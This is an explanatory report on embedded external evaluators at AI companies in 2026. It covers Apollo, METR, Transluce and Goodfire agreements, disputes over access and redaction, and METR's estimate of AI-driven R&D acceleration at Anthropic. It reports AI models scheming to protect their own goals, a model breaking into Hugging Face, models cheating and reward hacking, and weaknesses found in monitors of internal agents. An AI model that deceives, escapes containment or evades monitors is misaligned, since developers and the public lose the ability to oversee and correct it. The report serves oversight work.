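Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) lists three weaknesses of testing only the final checkpoint. First, some of the worst risks arise while the company is using a model internally, when a misaligned model might run copies of itself without permission or tamper with the training of its successor. Second, the danger also depends on procedures that a test through an API can't examine, such as whether the company's monitors cover every use of a model and what staff do after an alarm. The third weakness is evaluation awareness.

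Testing only the final checkpoint can also miss what happened in training. Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) argues that a scheming model escapes detection only if it is good at judging when it can misbehave safely and nobody understands its reasoning well enough to predict what it would do in other situations. Suppose that halfway through training, a model writes that it is playing along to protect a goal of its own. The developer notices, adds examples of nicer-looking reasoning and continues training. After enough rounds of this, the model may have lost the goal or may only have stopped writing about it, and the final checkpoint could look the same either way.

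An outside team could look for such a change in the intermediate checkpoints, the training data, or a log of each problem the developer noticed and how it responded. Apollo thinks the log would be much easier to share than the data. A log might have helped with Claude Opus 4, where outsiders had only Anthropic's word that its repairs had removed the deception and not just hidden it. Even with a log, nobody yet knows how much correction of this kind is too much. Apollo also worries that a developer's own staff will be under pressure to conclude that a failure is easy to explain and fix.

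These reviews can run alongside training, so they need not delay a launch. Apollo suggests keeping the early ones separate from the release schedule, because their main value is building the skill. That makes them easier for a developer to accept, but if no launch waits for a review, its findings may serve only as documentation.

Apollo is very uncertain whether scheming is easier to see during training. It also has a stake in the answer, since it intends to do this work.

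### The Hugging Face incident

The case for examining internal use became much stronger in July 2026, when an OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI never planned to release the model mainly responsible, so outside evaluators would not have received it for pre-release testing. Apollo Research is therefore right that testing final checkpoints could not have caught the incident.

Outside tests had still given a hint a few weeks earlier, when METR caught GPT-5.6 Sol, a model of about the same size, cheating unusually often. Such a test can show that a company's models tend to break rules, but not whether the company's network restrictions will contain those models.

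METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control untrustworthy AI, then spent six days at OpenAI investigating what the agents had done. According to Charnock and colleagues, the investigators could not query the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data. The incident was also so large that they had to hand much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

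Earlier visits may have been more useful. In March, one METR employee spent three weeks testing some of the systems that monitor Anthropic's internal agents and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. METR and Redwood also carried out a three-week exercise at OpenAI and found vulnerabilities in the monitoring of internal agents that OpenAI had in place up to July 21. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), OpenAI says it has patched those that affected its production systems, but METR has not verified this.

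These results make it plausible that an embedded team could have found the weakness before the break-in. But the team would have had to examine the restrictions around that particular evaluation, and a company of OpenAI's size has many systems to examine.

### The pledges of September 2026

That September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on every frontier AI company to give a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". The team would verify that the company followed its safety practices, report incidents, and help assess training processes as well as finished models. Amodei wrote that Anthropic was committing to this whatever its rivals did. On September 12, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised employee-like access. Charnock and colleagues note that Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support.

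Amodei named METR as a possible evaluator and compared the plan to banking, where regulators sometimes place supervisors among a bank's employees. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) answers its title question "No." METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks METR would probably have to withdraw from such work under accountants' independence rules, and that it is too small for the job.

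Gyges's other objection, that Anthropic can take away any authority METR has over it, is harder to answer. A bank, by contrast, can't dismiss its supervisors because it dislikes their findings. METR's critical reviews of Anthropic's risk reports suggest that its staff can be frank despite their friendships, but this doesn't give them any power over the company.

On September 18 the AI Evaluator Forum, the association behind the AEF-1 standard, published an open letter on how companies should do this. More than 100 people signed it, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) sets five conditions:

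- The evaluators are independent. The company doesn't own or govern them, has no other significant business with them, and never makes payment depend on their findings.
- The company hosts several organisations with different expertise and lets them disagree with each other and with its staff.
- Evaluators can publish their findings and speak to the board without a filter. Redaction has a time limit and protects only a few interests, such as intellectual property, privacy and security.
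- Evaluators have protection against retaliation, including lawsuits and loss of funding.
- They get the same access as senior employees who do comparable risk assessments, except to sensitive data about customers and other third parties.

A company could meet all five conditions and still ignore every finding, because the letter covers only whether outsiders can believe an assessment, not what the company should do with it.

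Charnock and colleagues, most of whom work at the research group GovAI, go further. They want embedded assessments to cover at least how a company monitors its internal agents, what restrictions it places on them, and whether its models are aligned. A company that denied a request for information would have to give the evaluator a reason. Evaluators would publish detailed reports at least every quarter and keep editorial control over them.

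They also propose making one senior employee formally accountable for reviewing the findings and overseeing the response. Serious or unresolved concerns would go to the board or another oversight body, such as Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. The company would publish which recommendations it intended to adopt and report on its progress. Once the practice is more mature, the worst unresolved concerns would go to a government body.

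Charnock and colleagues want the work to be continuous because models and safeguards change quickly, and a team that stays can check whether a fix still works. Evaluators who visit for a few weeks approve systems that the company may replace the next month. But permanent evaluators will see more secrets, some by accident. The proposal would limit this by keeping them away from unrelated work, controlling what they can take off the premises, and making them wait before they can join a competitor. A permanent team may also grow close to the company's staff, which is a serious problem if Gyges is right about how close evaluators and developers already are.

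### What the agreements provide

Anthropic announced on October 15 that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors, so it wants outsiders to examine the private information and publish their reasoned conclusions. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic aims to propose by December 15 how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding and independence.

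OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on November 16 and presented them as fulfilling its commitments under the White House Accord. Transluce is a nonprofit that studies how AI models behave. Goodfire is an interpretability company, meaning it studies what happens inside a model as it runs.

| Evaluator and host | Duration | Staff | Access | Payment | Redaction | Escalation |
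|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Ongoing, from October | 6 | Similar to Anthropic's own risk assessment teams | None | Within set categories, which Anthropic interprets | Unclear |
| Apollo at OpenAI | 4 months | 6 | Selected models, checkpoints, training data and monitoring systems | Unclear | Confidential information, but not findings that are merely unfavourable | Unclear |
| Transluce at OpenAI | 6 weeks, from early December | Number unclear, OpenAI approves each person | A handful of models, selected alignment tests, past transcripts | None | Intellectual property and other non-public information | To executives, then a board committee |
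| METR at OpenAI | Unclear | Unclear | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from one large training run | None | Unclear | Unclear |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Unclear | Interpretability researchers | Model internals | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |

The teams are much larger than before. If all six of Apollo's people work full time, they will put in about 100 person-weeks, compared with three person-weeks for METR's first visit to Anthropic.

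Anthropic's terms with METR are the broadest of the five. Anthropic says it can't veto findings, but it does decide whether a passage falls into one of the categories it may redact. A company that interpreted "commercially sensitive" loosely could remove a lot without breaking the agreement.

Apollo Research will assess four claims about OpenAI's models: that training did not encourage them to subvert their developers' control, that strong tests don't bring out such behaviour, that it has not occurred during internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats the right to explain the limits of this work publicly as essential.

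According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo has agreed not to report what it learns by talking to employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. This is a significant restriction because conversations with staff are one of the main advantages of being on site. But if OpenAI refuses to attest to something, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. Repeated refusals would look bad, which gives OpenAI some reason to cooperate.

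Transluce will review OpenAI's own tests for deception, manipulation and reward hacking (earning a high score by exploiting a flaw in how a task is graded). In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce says that its staff can request more access at any time, that OpenAI will decide on each request, and that the final report will list which requests OpenAI approved and declined.

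Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The model that broke into Hugging Face was one of these, so the public would learn nothing from a Transluce test of a similar model. However, the complete findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which an ordinary pre-release test doesn't guarantee.

In its first assessment at OpenAI, METR looks for misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run to date, including failures that OpenAI's tests and monitors may have missed. METR chooses its own priorities within that run. Goodfire will publish some of its findings, but they are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, who will use them to improve safety. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. It may still make the models safer, but it does less to inform anyone outside the company.

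### The dispute over "employee-like" access

Two of OpenAI's four evaluators have said publicly that their access falls short. Transluce wrote that its access "is not comparable" to an employee's. Before starting, Apollo said the terms did not meet its standards for a credible embedded evaluation. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, later said OpenAI was treating the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training". Researchers at the group Nightingale warned that Apollo might be unable to reach a definitive result.

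Mowshowitz is glad that OpenAI voluntarily chose credible evaluators, but argues that the agreements don't meet Altman's pledge. OpenAI's announcement cited the White House Accord but not the pledge, which made Mowshowitz suspect the company was backing away from it. Former OpenAI safety researchers also found the conditions unacceptable.

OpenAI says each assessor should get what its evaluation needs, and that assessors can use "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", including source code, training data and discussions with the engineers responsible. It calls these agreements a first phase. Transluce expects a fuller assessment in early 2027 with broader access, though the two sides have not settled the details.

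Matching access to the task is reasonable when the task is narrow, but Apollo's tasks are broad. By examining one part of one model's training, Apollo could show that OpenAI's training sometimes rewards subversion, since a single clear example would be enough. It could not show that the training never does, so it can disprove the claims it was hired to assess but can't confirm them.

If OpenAI chooses which part of training the evaluators examine, it might offer the part it understands best and has already cleaned up, even without meaning to mislead anyone. METR's freedom to set its own priorities partly guards against this, but OpenAI's agreement with METR covers only one run.

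### METR's findings at Anthropic

METR's assessment of AI research at Anthropic shows what an embedded team can learn with better access. METR examined how much AI is speeding up the development of more capable AI. If the effect is large, each generation of models could help produce the next one faster, and people would have less time to notice and fix problems.

METR worked on this from August 12 to October 29, 2026, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. It held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) notes that METR saw scores for unreleased models but neither requested nor received access to the models themselves.

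Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3. Part of the evidence came from an index that combines many benchmarks:

| Analysis | Rate of progress since October 2025, relative to the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| METR's main estimate | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
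| Range under other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| With models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

The confidence interval covers only uncertainty in each model's score. The wider range of 1.1 to 2.9 comes from choices such as how to model the difficulty of the tasks, and METR said most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. If Anthropic's progress was unusually slow in the earlier period, the comparison also makes its later progress look more impressive than it is.

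METR's staff guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the speed-up by October, though they were very uncertain. They were confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it. One researcher told them that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up, and now try many more ideas. In informal polls, employees said that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated these polls as very loose evidence. They don't show that the company improves its models 12 times faster, because an experiment that takes an employee an hour to set up may still take days to run.

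Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors, less than a year away. This extrapolation depends heavily on an uncertain trend. According to Bot Mutiny, METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, although Anthropic's researchers described early signs of such contributions.

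METR also checked Anthropic's own account. Anthropic's public report in August described the speed-up from AI as significant but short of a doubling. In the private version that METR read, the central estimate was just under two, and Anthropic considered it "plausible" that the true figure was above two. Brinsa recounts that METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. Nobody could have made this criticism from the public report alone, because a reader who sees "less than two" may well assume a much lower figure, such as 1.3.

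METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published alongside the main assessment, covers the August report. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low, but thought those models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

### Evidence the public can't see

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from the main assessment. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens by stating that METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could speed up other AI developers.

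METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. The redacted evidence includes estimates of how fast Anthropic's algorithms are improving and details of possible bottlenecks. Much of it had several plausible interpretations, so another expert might have read it differently. METR wrote that readers have to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

In late November Liam Byrne, who chairs the British House of Commons committee on business and science, wrote to Anthropic about the redactions. White (2026) replied for the company on December 4 in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, saying that it could not give the committee the unredacted report or the missing information. White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work", and said that Anthropic broadly agreed with METR's conclusions.

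Anthropic's reason is serious, since someone who believes that AI is advancing too fast should not want to publish a guide to speeding it up. But the same evidence would help a legislator decide whether Anthropic itself should slow down. A company can also let a few officials read a document under strict rules without publishing it, but White's letter does not offer that. The redactions don't seem to have hidden an embarrassing conclusion, since the published conclusion is already alarming.

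While the work was under way, Anthropic also dropped METR's planned check of how the company divided its computing power between improving capabilities and safety, before METR had reached any conclusion. A bank supervisor would not normally lose a line of inquiry this way. METR also disclosed that one team member had discussed a job with Anthropic during the period and declined an offer. A colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. Bot Mutiny adds that METR acknowledged its criticism of redactions could affect its future access to companies.

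### After a serious finding

To produce failure signals, an embedded assessment has to meet the same four conditions as a short test.

Embedding helps most with the quality of the evidence. An evaluator who can read training records and question engineers is more likely to distinguish a sound model from one that behaves well only in tests. But evaluators who work from the developer's data may repeat its mistakes. If Anthropic's internal benchmarks are misleading, for example, METR's estimate is too. A team that also runs its own tests on the models, as Transluce can, has some protection against this.

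An embedded team that watches training can also find and report flaws much earlier, while changes are still easy to make and before the company has promised anything to customers. In the release example, the long test was worth more than three times as much when the company could still hold the model with little loss.

But early access doesn't guarantee early publication. METR published its view of Anthropic's July 15 models 113 days later. If Anthropic really is moving at twice its old pace, it made as much progress in that time as it once did in more than seven months. Anthropic may well have heard METR's doubts sooner, but by the time the public and legislators could read them, the company had probably already improved on those models.

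Agreements differ in whether findings reach people with authority. Transluce has the clearest route, since the board committee that oversees safety at OpenAI will receive its full findings and Transluce can raise concerns with the committee directly. Anthropic's leaders evidently read METR's assessment, since Sam McCandlish, a co-founder and the company's Responsible Scaling Officer, said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own.

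None of the five arrangements is known to include a rule about what those people must do. No published term requires the company to respond to a serious finding by pausing a training run, delaying a release or even giving a written answer before it goes ahead. Charnock and colleagues would require a public response from the company, but their main recommendations do not include an automatic pause either. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluation "may not amount to much" if findings have little influence on development decisions.

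Anthropic has since slowed down in some ways. EconoTimes reported in December that Anthropic had postponed its next large pretraining run (the first and longest stage of training) until at least January 2027 and had introduced a 14-day wait before a newly trained frontier model can be used for research. METR's assessment may have contributed to these decisions. But Amodei had already called for the industry to slow down in September, before METR finished, so Anthropic might have taken the same steps even if METR had found a speed-up of only 1.3.

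A 14-day interval would be a natural point at which to give embedded evaluators some influence. Anthropic could promise not to use a new model in research until the company has answered in writing any serious concern the evaluators raise. OpenAI could make the same promise for the safety reviews a model must pass before staff use it and before release. The evaluators would not have a veto, since the company could answer the concern and proceed.

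Apollo's approach, which tests specific safety claims, would make such a rule easier to apply. OpenAI halted training in September because an incident contradicted a written assumption in its safety case, and an evaluator who disproved an assumption like that would be hard to ignore. Transluce will be able to read some of OpenAI's safety case documents, but its published escalation procedure covers disagreements about access, redactions and other working conditions. If Transluce concludes that OpenAI's tests would miss a deceptive model, the board committee will get the full report, but no published term requires OpenAI to fix the tests before it trains or releases its next model.
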